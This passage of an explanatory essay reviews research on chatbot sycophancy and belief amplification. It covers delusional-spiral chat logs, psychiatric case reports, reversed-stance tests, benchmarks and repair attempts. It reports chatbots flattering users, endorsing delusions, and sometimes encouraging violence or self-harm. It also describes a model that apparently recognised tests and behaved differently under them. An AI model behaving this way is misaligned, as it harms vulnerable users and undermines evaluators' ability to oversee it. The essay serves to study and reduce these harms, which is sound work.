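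NAPAC had received 36,700 calls over nine years, and 1,310 of them (about 3.6%) mentioned organised ritual abuse. These totals do not show how large the recent rise was, and Shaw did not say how many callers had mentioned ChatGPT. Her evidence is not enough to show that ChatGPT is driving the rise, as the headline claims.

The rise may be good news. Organised ritual abuse does happen. British courts have acknowledged ritualistic practices in 14 sexual abuse cases since 1982, and in 2025 members of a Scottish paedophile ring who had posed as witches and wizards went to prison. NAPAC's *New Report and Guidance on Organised Ritual Abuse* describes such cases as "not common, but neither are they vanishingly rare". Some victims may find it easier to tell a chatbot first, because it will not look shocked, and the chatbot helps them if it then gives them the number of a support line.

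But the chatbot may also have suggested the idea of abuse to some callers, as Greg Zimmerman's therapist did to him. A user who describes nightmares and asks whether they could be a sign of ritual abuse may get a sympathetic reply that treats the idea as plausible. Chatbots' training data presumably includes the survivors' books of the 1990s as well as criticism of them.

We would expect more calls on either account, so the rise doesn't help us choose between them. It could also have more ordinary causes. More people now use ChatGPT in general, and publicity about ritual abuse has grown, partly because NAPAC and Britain's police chiefs published their report on it in July 2025, though the rise began before then. If ChatGPT now refers an equally large share of the callers who report other kinds of abuse, people may simply be using it to find telephone numbers.

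Chat logs would be much better evidence, because they show who mentioned ritual abuse first. If a woman described something she had always remembered and the chatbot gave her NAPAC's number, it helped her disclose. If she mentioned only bad dreams and the chatbot brought up cults, her later memories deserve the same caution as those from a suggestive therapist. Researchers in the 1990s seldom had such records.

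Investigators could also repeat Geraerts and colleagues' blinded search for corroboration, comparing callers who had always remembered the abuse with callers who first remembered it while using a chatbot. NAPAC wants police both to take disclosures seriously and to carry out "timely, professional investigation", and it calls sensational conspiracy stories a distraction from real crimes. In the meantime, a referral from ChatGPT is no reason to give a caller less support.

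### Nineteen sets of chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 users who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

The researchers drew up a list of 28 codes, or things to look for in a message, such as flattery, suicidal thoughts or a claim by the chatbot to be conscious. There were too many messages for people to label, so the researchers used one of Google's Gemini models. In a sample of 560, the model's judgments matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time. It did worse on some codes. For example, when two of the researchers read all 133 messages it had labeled as a user expressing violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82. The percentages for the other codes are therefore approximate.

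About half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel, and about half had discussed whether the AI was sentient. All the users treated the chatbot as a person at some point. One began by writing fiction with it and came to believe it was a living version of one of the characters. Another died by suicide while exchanging messages with it.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the researchers' definition, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as more than 80%. The definition is broad enough to include summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners also do and which the chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages. More worryingly, 37.5% of their messages attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes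 multibillion-dollar IP".

Mehta and colleagues analyzed the same people's logs and found that the chatbots also endorsed delusions more often than the users did, in 28.6% of their messages compared with 15.3%. This suggests that the chatbots did more than echo the users, although longer messages would also leave more room for an endorsement.

Some of the replies were dangerous regardless of what had caused the user's state of mind. Moore and colleagues found that when users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them about a third of the time and discouraged them about a sixth of the time. There were only 69 suicidal messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after just over half of them, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about one in ten, or roughly seven messages.

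These logs cannot show how likely a chatbot is to harm its users, because the researchers selected people who had already come to harm. They found these people through public announcements, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people hurt by chatbots, and left out logs with no sign of delusions. People who received the same flattery but were unaffected by it had no reason to volunteer.

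To find out whether harmed users encountered more sycophancy than others, researchers would need logs from similar people who were not harmed. If 70% of the messages in those logs were also sycophantic, a high rate of sycophancy would not help identify the users in danger. Sycophancy could still have caused harm, though, since the same flattery may be harmless to most people and disastrous for a few.

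### Hallucinating with a chatbot

When a chatbot makes something up, people often say that it has hallucinated. In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) thinks this picture, in which a machine passes its errors on to a person, leaves out cases where a false belief develops as the two talk. Osler calls this hallucinating with AI.

Her main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who spent weeks in December 2021 telling a companion chatbot called Sarai that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin of the Sith, the villains of the Star Wars films. Sarai told him that he was "well trained" and that the plan could work. He went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow.

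Osler draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can be spread across a person's brain, tools and other people. A man with Alzheimer's disease may use a notebook as his memory, and a long-married couple may piece together a holiday that neither could recall alone. A chatbot can keep and organise the user's thoughts as a notebook does, and also answer like a companion. Unlike a notebook, a companion can agree with the user, which can make a private idea feel like a shared fact.

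This helps explain why a chatbot might entrench a delusion more than a diary or a self-help book would. Osler's example of the couple also suggests what goes wrong. Both were on the holiday, so each can correct the other's mistakes. A chatbot knows little about a user's past except what the user has told it, so its agreement about that past adds almost nothing. Osler's account is a way of describing such cases, but it does not establish what caused them. Chail had been diagnosed with delusions and hallucinations, and nobody knows what he would have done without Sarai.

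### A woman looking for her brother

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had fuller information about a 26-year-old woman they call Ms. A. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes both her medical history and her chat logs. She worked in medicine and understood how language models work. She took a stimulant for attention-deficit disorder and an antidepressant, and she had never had psychosis, a state in which people lose touch with reality and may have delusions or hallucinations.

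After 36 sleepless hours on call, she began using GPT-4o. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wondered whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She stayed up another night asking the chatbot to "unlock" information about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy".

At first the chatbot warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and said that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could talk to her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions went away with antipsychotic medication, and she left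 after seven days.

Three months later she became ill again. In the meantime her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had lost sleep while travelling. She was still using ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5, and found the new model "much harder to manipulate". The delusion about her brother came back anyway, largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot played a part in forming her first delusions. The second episode makes it harder to judge how large that part was, because lost sleep and a stimulant seem to have been nearly enough to cause it by themselves. But a delusion may return more easily than it first forms, and the chatbot had helped her form this one.

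### How rare are such cases?

People often call cases like hers "AI psychosis". According to Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients at his Boston hospital when he read about it in the news, but the wave never came.

The best count so far comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients with delusions involving AI. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, and classified 28 of them, about one in 7,700, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. They published the results in JAMA Psychiatry in October, and Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises them.

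Among these 28 patients, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 3% of the time.

Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks that people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable because strange things are happening to them and they are "hungry for answers". This is plausible, and many clients of recovered memory therapists were also looking for an explanation for their distress. But age could explain some of the gap. Psychosis most often begins between about 18 and 21, and Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites survey data showing that 22% of Americans of that age use generative AI for mental health advice. Young patients would be common among the chatbot cases even if early psychosis did not make anyone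 more susceptible.

In 64% of the cases, the researchers judged that the chatbot had made existing symptoms worse. In another 21%, the delusion was about the chatbot itself. The chatbot rarely seemed to have set off new symptoms. If those judgments are right, chatbots mostly amplified delusions that had already begun. The researchers relied on whatever each patient's clinician had written down, and they used a rating system that nobody has validated clinically.

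Bergson and colleagues also point out that 24 of the 28 cases (86%) came after OpenAI released the notably sycophantic GPT-4o in May 2024. The months after the release made up only 57% of the study period. Sycophancy may have contributed, but chatbots also became more popular in those months, and doctors had more reason to ask about them after the first news reports.

The figure of one in 7,700 doesn't measure the risk that a chatbot poses to its users, because many of the patients had come for other problems or had never used a chatbot. The rate among heavy users with a tendency to psychosis could be far higher. Clinicians who didn't ask about chatbots would have missed cases, and so would a search of one hospital's records. Some people in delusional spirals never see a psychiatrist, so someone who spends three months and his savings on an imaginary discovery in physics may be badly harmed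 without appearing in figures like these.

### Which came first?

Becoming ill may also lead people to use chatbots more. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist who worked on Ms. A's case, has a patient with bipolar disorder who showers a lot during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of mania and do not cause it. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Sarma suggests that heavy chatbot use may sometimes be a symptom in the same way. Someone who is sleeping badly and full of urgent ideas has a reason to use a chatbot at four in the morning, when nobody else is awake.

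Sarma also thinks chatbots may make an episode worse or bring it on sooner. He thinks a chatbot is unlikely to cause psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says nobody knows for sure, so he prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis". UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* quotes him calling the question a "chicken and egg" problem.

His group is now asking patients at UCSF's clinics for their chat logs to compare with their medical records. This should help establish the order of events. If a patient's sleep and mood changed before her chatbot use rose, the illness probably came first, though the replies might still have made it worse. Model changes could also provide evidence, because users do not choose when a company replaces a sycophantic chatbot with a more critical one. A drop in new cases straight after such a change would be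 hard to explain if chatbot use were only a symptom.

Chan's and Cheng's teams randomly assigned the replies people got, so reverse causation does not explain their results. But their experiments measured modest changes, such as misremembering a getaway car, in people who were not delusional. They do not show that agreeable chatbots can make someone ill enough to need a stay in hospital.

A chatbot may do harm even when the illness came first. Beth Rutherford had disturbing dreams before her counsellor interpreted them, and the interpretation still did great damage. UCSF Magazine describes a patient who worries about her health and tells ChatGPT about an ache or pain twenty times a day. Each time it sensibly replies that this sounds normal and that she should call a doctor if she notices more serious symptoms. The reassurance was not working, and a friend would have noticed this by the third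 or fourth time.

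## How can belief amplification by a chatbot be detected?

Every reply ChatGPT gave the worried patient was sensible, so nobody would find the problem by reading just one. A single reply also can't show why a chatbot agreed with someone. If a man says his colleagues are excluding him and the chatbot answers that he is probably right, the answer may be based on the facts he gave or only on his suspicion.

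When the facilitator and the disabled person in FC had both seen a picture of a key, the answer "key" could have come from either of them, so researchers showed them different pictures to find out who was answering. A tester can similarly change what a chatbot's user believes while the truth stays the same, and check whether the chatbot's answers match the belief or the truth.

### Separating the user from the truth

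Suppose a tester collects 50 true claims and 50 false ones and puts each to a chatbot twice, in separate conversations. The user believes the claim in one conversation and doubts it in the other, and the rest of the message is identical. In this invented example, the chatbot endorses the claims at these rates:

| | User believes the claim | User doubts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 92% | 38% |
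| False claims | 88% | 32% |

Each row compares responses to believing and doubting users while the truth of the claims stays the same. Endorsement of true claims falls by 54 points, from 92% when the user believes them to 38% when the user doubts them. For false claims, it falls by 56 points, from 88% to 32%. The user's stance therefore changes endorsement by 55 points on average.

Within each column, the user's stance stays the same and only the truth of the claim changes. The chatbot endorses true claims 4 points more often than false ones when the user believes them (92 − 88) and 6 points more often when the user doubts them (38 − 32), an average difference of only 5 points.

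Well-informed users might never notice the amplification. If they believed only the true claims and doubted only the false ones, the chatbot would be right about 92% of the true claims and 68% of the false ones, or 80% overall. For users who were wrong about every claim, it would be right 25% of the time. Facilitated communication also looked reliable as long as the facilitator knew the answer.

This chatbot's agreement is very weak evidence that a person's belief is true. It endorses 92% of her true beliefs and 88% of her false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, so its agreement should raise 50% confidence only to 51%. Its disagreement is rarer but stronger evidence. It rejects 8% of true beliefs and 12% of false ones, so a rejection should lower 50% confidence to 40%.

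A user's opinion can reasonably influence a chatbot's answer. If the chatbot has no information about a restaurant and the user says it is good, her opinion is the best evidence available. But the chatbot's agreement then adds no new evidence, and she would be counting her own opinion twice if she took that agreement as confirmation.

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put more than 42,000 factual questions to 14 models, first alone, then with a correct opinion from the user, and then with an incorrect one. Every model was most accurate when the user was right and least accurate when the user was wrong. Larger models resisted wrong opinions better. Each question had one short answer that a computer could check, so the results did not depend on anyone's judgment of what counts as sycophancy.

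### Asking from both sides

Testers can use a reversed-stance test even when there is no answer they could look up, as with many of the things people discuss with chatbots. The user asserts something in one conversation and the opposite in another, and a chatbot that agrees both times must be following the user at least once.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tried this on 25 topics with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model. On seven of the topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, the model usually agreed with both sides, at an average rate of 93%. It also agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies. That result alone might have looked like sycophancy, but the model rejected the opposite claim about as often, so it was favouring books whatever the user said. On settled facts such as the shape of the Earth, it agreed with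 the false version less than 6% of the time.

These figures are weak evidence about current chatbots, and Buchan had told the model to answer like a friend in a casual conversation, which may have made it more likely to agree. Still, they show why a tester has to ask from both sides. Buchan also found that an adjustment meant to reduce sycophancy made the model less likely to agree that the Earth is round. A test with only false claims would have missed this and made the adjustment look like a success.

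The same method would work in the case of the man who was not invited to lunch. A tester could describe the same week from a colleague's point of view and check whether the chatbot sides with whoever is telling the story.

The test could also help with the calls about ritual abuse. A tester could describe the same nightmares twice, once as someone who suspects childhood abuse and once as someone who blames stress at work. If the chatbot called both explanations likely, its agreement would not be evidence of where the nightmares came from. The test could show whether a real caller should give any weight to ChatGPT's opinion, though not whether she had been abused.

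### Whose claim is it?

A tester can also attribute the same claim to different people, writing "I think the answer is X" in one conversation and "My friend said that the answer is X" in another. If the chatbot endorses the claim only when it is presented as the user's own, it is probably responding to the user's attachment to the claim.

Seo's team tried 21 ways of presenting an opinion to a chatbot. The chatbot's accuracy fell most, from 57% to 28%, when the user presented a wrong answer as one they shared ("We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?"). The next largest drop, 16 points, came from crediting the wrong answer to an expert in the field. Crediting it to ChatGPT had less effect. Whether users called themselves experts made almost no difference.

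A third person is therefore not automatically neutral. If a tester compares "I think" with "an expert said", the expert may influence the chatbot in place of the user. A friend with no special knowledge is a better choice. Seo and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, so the results may differ for the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

The form of a user's sentence also affects how a chatbot responds. *SWAY* (2026), which proposes a measure of sycophancy, cites experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions. Models were also more sycophantic when users wrote in the first person. Testers who compare two versions of a claim should therefore phrase both as statements or both as questions.

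Ordinary users can try a version of this test. In *AI Craziness Notes*, the blogger thezvi advises people who believe a chatbot has helped them make a scientific breakthrough to ask another model to criticise the idea, without revealing that it is theirs. The blogger warns that models often flatter such ideas anyway. A favourable review is therefore weak evidence, and an unfavourable one deserves more attention.

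### Judging the claim in a fresh conversation

In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) describes a simple check on what a model says deep in a conversation. Luthra used simulated users to discuss delusional ideas with chatbots, then presented claims the chatbots had affirmed to the models without the preceding conversation. The models now criticised the claims correctly, so ignorance does not explain why they had agreed before.

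This experiment was informal. Luthra used three models (Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a version of Qwen) but ran most of the tests only on Haiku 5.5, with small samples. Six of the simulated users posed as AI agents instead of people, and the models were more critical of them. Removing the emotional content from the users' messages had no clear effect, though that result also comes from one model and few conversations.

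A fresh conversation also removes many things at once, including the user's insistence and all the chatbot's earlier replies, so the comparison shows that something in the conversation changed the verdict but not which part. Luthra suspects that the model's own earlier agreement caused the change but has not tested this. A tester could do so by restoring one part at a time, for example keeping the user's messages but replacing the chatbot's agreeable replies with neutral ones.

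Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues used a similar check in a larger study of seven older models, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", and repeated each one 50 times within a conversation. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed three of them at the first attempt and 18 at the fiftieth. The researchers then gave the models their own false answers in new conversations, and most models corrected them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had affirmed false statements in only four of 5,000 replies, but it corrected none of the four. A model that has a fact wrong may get it wrong in the new conversation too.

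### Longer tests

Tests of one or two exchanges are easy to run, but delusional spirals can last for thousands of messages. In a study of medical questions, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), five models gave sycophantic answers in 2.5% of single exchanges and 7% of longer conversations. One of the five stayed below 1% in both.

Newer benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, therefore pressure models for longer. *SPINE* (2026) runs for up to 25 turns and bases each new challenge on the model's last reply. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes another kind of benchmark, which uses debates with no correct answer. It counts how many turns pass before a model first changes its position and how often the model changes position after that.

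A chatbot that changes its position isn't always at fault, since the user may have made a good point. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a benchmark called SycEval, which avoids this problem by starting from questions with known answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* counts a change under pressure as harmful only when the model goes from a right answer to a wrong one, not when it goes from wrong to right. In a debate with no known answer, a tester could instead have the user repeat an opinion more forcefully without adding any reasons, so that if the model gives way, the only new information it had was the user's insistence.

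Kindness can also look like sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) has 500 scenarios of ten turns each. In one, a user anxious about a performance review presses the chatbot to justify manipulating test data. *FIGS* separately scores whether the chatbot keeps or changes its position appropriately and whether it acknowledges what the user has shared. A chatbot can do well on both by taking the anxiety seriously and still refusing to defend the manipulation. If developers used only one score for agreeableness, they might make a chatbot colder without making it more truthful.

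Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real conversations instead of invented ones. They took 589 excerpts, most of about twenty messages, from the chat logs of 18 people who said chatbots had harmed them. At each point where the user had written something, a newer model read the conversation so far and wrote its own reply. An AI grader then looked for 16 kinds of behaviour. These are some of the rates for delusional behaviours, such as endorsing the user's delusion:

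| Who wrote the replies | Rate of delusional behaviours |
|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 86% |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning version | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% |

Every model did better than the original chatbots, but the researchers had picked these excerpts because the original replies were bad, so almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, improved from about 86% to 50% just by answering again. GPT-5.4 still did much better than GPT-4o did on its second attempt.

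A model can also do well on one measure and badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest rate of sycophancy, at 10%, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5% of the relevant replies, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4. When Moore and colleagues lengthened the conversation by putting another 350 earlier messages before the excerpt, failures to discourage self-harm in suicidal users rose from 30% to 41%.

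Longer chats don't make every model worse. 404 Media reports on a test of five models with a simulated user who showed signs of delusion. The safer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, became more cautious as the conversation went on.

In the replayed conversations, the user's next message always comes from the original log, whatever the new model has just replied. If GPT-5.4 had talked a user out of an idea in the third message, the fourth would still have repeated it. Simulated conversations can avoid this limitation.

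### The Princeton audit

Researchers usually test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets developers send thousands of messages automatically. Most people instead use an app or website, where the company may add its own instructions and filters, so API tests may not reflect the responses users see.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 conversations held through the API with ones held on the ChatGPT website. The team, mostly from Princeton University, chose fourteen opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and pseudoscience. They used each message with both models in both settings, which made 56 conversations of 20 turns each. A Chinese model, Kimi K2, played the user. On the website, research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand.

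Two assistants graded every reply for bad behaviours, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and good ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website. It also suggested outside help forty times as often on the website. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, so testers who use the API cannot assume that the website is always safer.

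On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5. In one conversation about vaccines, it offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo and told the simulated user, "You're turning quiet suspicion into structured scrutiny". But GPT-5 averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply and was more often sycophantic than critical.

The two models suggested outside help about equally often on the website, but at different times. GPT-4o suggested it most in the fourth turn and less after that, while GPT-5 suggested it most near the end. An average over the whole conversation would not show this difference, which matters because a user who is becoming more delusional needs the help more at the end.

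Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October results with another researcher's August results from the same openings. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good through the API. By October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, which suggests that the difference came from GPT-5 and not from the test. Because companies can update a model without changing its name, test results should include the date of the test.

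The exact ratios are uncertain because the audit included only fourteen conversations for each combination of model and access. The audit also used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which kept one conversation from affecting the next, so it could not test how the chatbot's memory of a user might contribute to a spiral.

### What can spoil a test

Grading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so many researchers use an AI model as the grader. In *AI induced psychosis*, whose simulated users Luthra adapted, an AI gave all the grades. A grader whose training favoured agreement may give sycophantic replies good marks. This is less of a problem when the grader only compares a reply with a known answer than when it judges whether the reply was too supportive.

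DelusionEval used GPT-5.1 as its grader. GPT-5.1 comes from the same company as GPT-5.4 and might grade replies that resemble its own more leniently. The earlier study of the chat logs checked the grading method against human raters, but with a different model as grader.

Human graders are also imperfect. In the Princeton audit, the correlation between the two assistants' grades for individual replies was only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect. Each assistant agreed more with GPT-5's grades than with the other assistant's, and the main results were the same whoever did the grading. But people also tend to like agreeable replies, so agreement between human and AI graders doesn't rule out a shared bias. Testers can reduce the problem by hiding from the grader which side the user was on and checking the grader on claims with known answers.

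Another weakness is that simulated users can behave unrealistically. In one of the Princeton conversations, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and later at the hospital, all while still typing to ChatGPT. The chatbot responded positively throughout. *FIGS* criticises other long tests for extreme and repetitive questioning that real people would rarely attempt.

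Simulated users may also be too obviously ill. Real delusions can start with an odd idea that a chatbot could easily mistake for curiosity. McGill University describes a test of eight models that allowed for this by making half of its sixteen scenarios subtle.

Every simulated user in *AI induced psychosis* became more delusional as the conversation went on. If this was scripted, the test can show how a chatbot responds to a delusion but not whether the chatbot made it worse. A simulated user whose confidence in the delusion depends on the chatbot's replies would be better, but the results would depend on how well the simulation predicts real people.

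Models may also behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2 and found internal signs in 43% of transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

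Those audits covered much more than sycophancy, but a model could well be more careful with a simulated user whose delusion looks staged. Testers could check this by comparing how it replies to simulated and real messages on the same subject.

### Measuring the change in people

A chatbot can fail all these tests without changing anyone's mind, so researchers also have to ask people how confident they are in their beliefs before and after they talk to the chatbot.

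Researchers also need a control group, because people's confidence can change when they think about a question for longer. Suppose, for example, that people who discuss a belief with a chatbot go from 60% confidence to 72%, while people who discuss an unrelated subject with it go from 60% to 65%. The first group's confidence rose by 12 points and the second group's by 5, so discussing the belief added about 7 points. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, they can rule out that the first group was already becoming more confident for some other reason.

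Those 7 points might still reflect ordinary learning. To find out, researchers can test both true and false beliefs. People are learning something if their confidence rises for true beliefs and falls for false ones. If it rises by about 7 points for both, the chatbot isn't helping them tell the difference. *SWAY* cites studies in which sycophantic models made people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth, so researchers who measured only confidence could mistake the increase for progress.

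A third group could talk to a less agreeable version of the same chatbot. The difference in results between the two versions would show how much of the rise came from sycophancy.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured changes like these in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, a study in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and it changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and reported more trust in AI. Users' ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring their beliefs.

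In another experiment, reported in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people named a conspiracy theory or other unfounded belief they held, and a chatbot argued against it. Their confidence in the belief fell by a similar amount whether the researchers described the chatbot as an AI or as a human expert. In both experiments, the researchers chose what the chatbot would try to persuade people of. A study of belief amplification would have to leave the chatbot's usual behavior unchanged and let users bring their own beliefs.

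One conversation may also be too short to show much amplification, since a delusional spiral can build over months. Researchers would need to ask people several times how confident they are in their beliefs, including after they stop using the chatbot.

Researchers could take volunteers who already use a chatbot, give half of them a less agreeable version, and compare the two groups over several months. This design avoids the ethical problem of giving people who are prone to psychosis a chatbot that the researchers expect to harm them.

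## How can it be prevented or undone?

Police interviewers faced a version of this problem long before chatbots existed. An officer who asks "What colour was the car?" before the witness has mentioned a car tells the witness that there was one. If the officer asks "What happened?" instead, the witness can mention a car without being prompted.

Good interviewers start with open questions and save specific ones for things the witness has already mentioned. They don't hint at the answer they expect or show approval when they hear it. In Wells and Bradfield's study, one approving remark made witnesses more confident in a wrong choice. Good interviewers also keep several explanations in mind and record the first account word for word, because later accounts may include things the witness picked up from the questions. Before anyone accuses a relative, someone should look for evidence that doesn't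 depend on the witness's memory.

*Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Oeberst and colleagues in which the interviewer's manner greatly affected how many people formed false memories. Participants had three interviews about childhood events that their parents had supposedly reported but that had never happened. With one group, the interviewers were friendly and applied little pressure. With the other, they used guided imagery, praised any details and urged people to try harder. By the third interview, 27% of the first group and 56% of the second had false memories.

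Pressure roughly doubled the rate, but 27% without pressure is still high. Some of those people may have been remembering real events that their parents had forgotten. The gentle interviewers had also told everyone that a parent remembered the event, and a neutral manner does not undo the effect of a false premise. Similarly, a therapist who kindly invites a client to describe her abuse in her own words and at her own pace is still telling her that she was abused.

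The American Psychological Association recommends similar restraint with recovered memories. It tells people choosing a therapist that no set of symptoms automatically shows that someone was abused. It advises them to be wary of therapists who offer childhood abuse as an instant explanation, and of those who dismiss a report of abuse without exploring it. It also says that nobody can be certain whether a recovered memory is true without other evidence.

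### Answering a frightening question

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot she has always felt anxious and asks whether this means she was abused as a child. A chatbot that leads her toward that belief might reply, "Lifelong anxiety is very common in survivors. The mind often hides what was too painful to bear, so not remembering it doesn't mean it didn't happen. It took courage to ask me this. Picture the house you grew up in. Is there a room you don't want to go into?"

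This sounds caring, and parts of it are true. But it treats a common symptom as a sign of abuse, explains away her lack of memories and praises her for suspecting something. It then asks her to imagine a scene, as recovered memory therapists did.

A better reply would be: "That sounds exhausting, and I can see why you want an explanation. You can't tell from anxiety alone whether you were abused. Some anxious people were, but many weren't, and anxiety has many other causes. What made you start wondering about this? If you remember something, you can tell me as much or as little as you like. If you don't, you don't need to search for a memory. A doctor or therapist can help with the anxiety either way."

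This reply doesn't tell her that she was not abused, because the chatbot has no more evidence for that than for the opposite. If she answers that her uncle used to come into her room at night, she is reporting a memory, and the chatbot should listen, ask whether she is safe now and offer her the number of a support line, without waiting for corroboration. If she answers that she has just read an article about repressed memories, the chatbot should not treat her interest in it as evidence that she was abused.

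She could save her first account of what she remembers before she reads or hears anything that might alter it. If she asks for help with a letter accusing her father, the chatbot could help her separate what she has always remembered from what came to mind later or during their conversation. It could also ask who else might know. But if a child may be in danger now, she should contact the police or child protection services straight away, without first looking for corroboration, which is their job.

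The same rules apply to less painful subjects. When the man says his colleagues did not invite him to lunch, the chatbot should ask how people in the office usually invite each other before it suggests a motive.

### Training and instructions

Developers can try to train a chatbot to reply this way. When Moore and colleagues had different models continue the same delusional conversations, GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o, which shows that improvement is possible. But companies change many things between models, so it is unclear from this comparison which changes helped.

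Making a chatbot kinder may be the wrong way to stop it from amplifying false beliefs. Moore and colleagues cite a 2025 paper that found that models trained for warmth and empathy were less reliable and more sycophantic. The better reply above is warm about the woman's exhaustion and neutral about her theory, and a model trained only to be warmer may not learn to make that distinction.

Developers can also add instructions to an existing model, which is much cheaper than retraining it. *Lost in Delusion* reports that telling a model to assess the user's distress before replying backfired. Instructions that addressed delusions directly and gave explicit guidance on how to reply worked better. But they depended on a classifier, a program that flags users who seem delusional, and it was unreliable, so the instructions might not appear when a user needed them.

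In a different setting, Costello and colleagues told chatbots to argue for conspiracy theories. The chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers also told them to provide only accurate information. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. This is good evidence about chatbots that have been told to mislead people, but weaker evidence about sycophantic ones, which can mislead a user by choosing true facts that suit her, as they did in simulations by Chandra and colleagues.

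### Corrections that fade

A user or a company might instead try to correct a chatbot once a conversation has gone wrong. Luthra tested three corrections with simulated users who had delusional ideas: telling the model to be honest, telling it that its replies had made the user more confident, and having it assess its own replies. Each time the model pushed back against the delusion, but it went back to agreeing within a few turns once the simulated user returned to the subject.

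These tests were small and mostly on one model, but a study of a model's internal patterns gives their results some support. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examined how these patterns shifted during a conversation in which the model reinforced misleading ideas about chakras, the body's supposed energy centres. When the researchers added an exchange in which the user asked the model to report anything problematic and it criticised its own replies, the patterns moved only part of the way back.

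Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, measured the problem on a larger scale. A simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then tried to undo the effect. One question was whether toads are frogs. They are, but the user insisted that they are different species. When the user then told the model to ignore this claim and answer only from factual knowledge, it still said they were different species.

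Shnaidman tried seven models on two sets of 500 questions, which made fourteen combinations, and counted how many returned almost exactly to their normal behaviour:

| Attempted repair | Combinations that recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user admits the claim was wrong, the model gets a stronger instruction to ignore it, or the model checks its own answer | 2–3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
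| A factual restatement of the task replaces the conversation | 12 |
| The conversation is deleted | 14 |

Deleting the conversation unsurprisingly let the models recover, because it left them with only the original question. The failure of the user's retraction is more informative, because it means that a person who realises she has been pushing a chatbot towards an answer cannot rely on it to recover when she tells it so. Removing some of the user's insistent messages helped, but in the cases Shnaidman examined, the models recovered fully only after every such message was removed.

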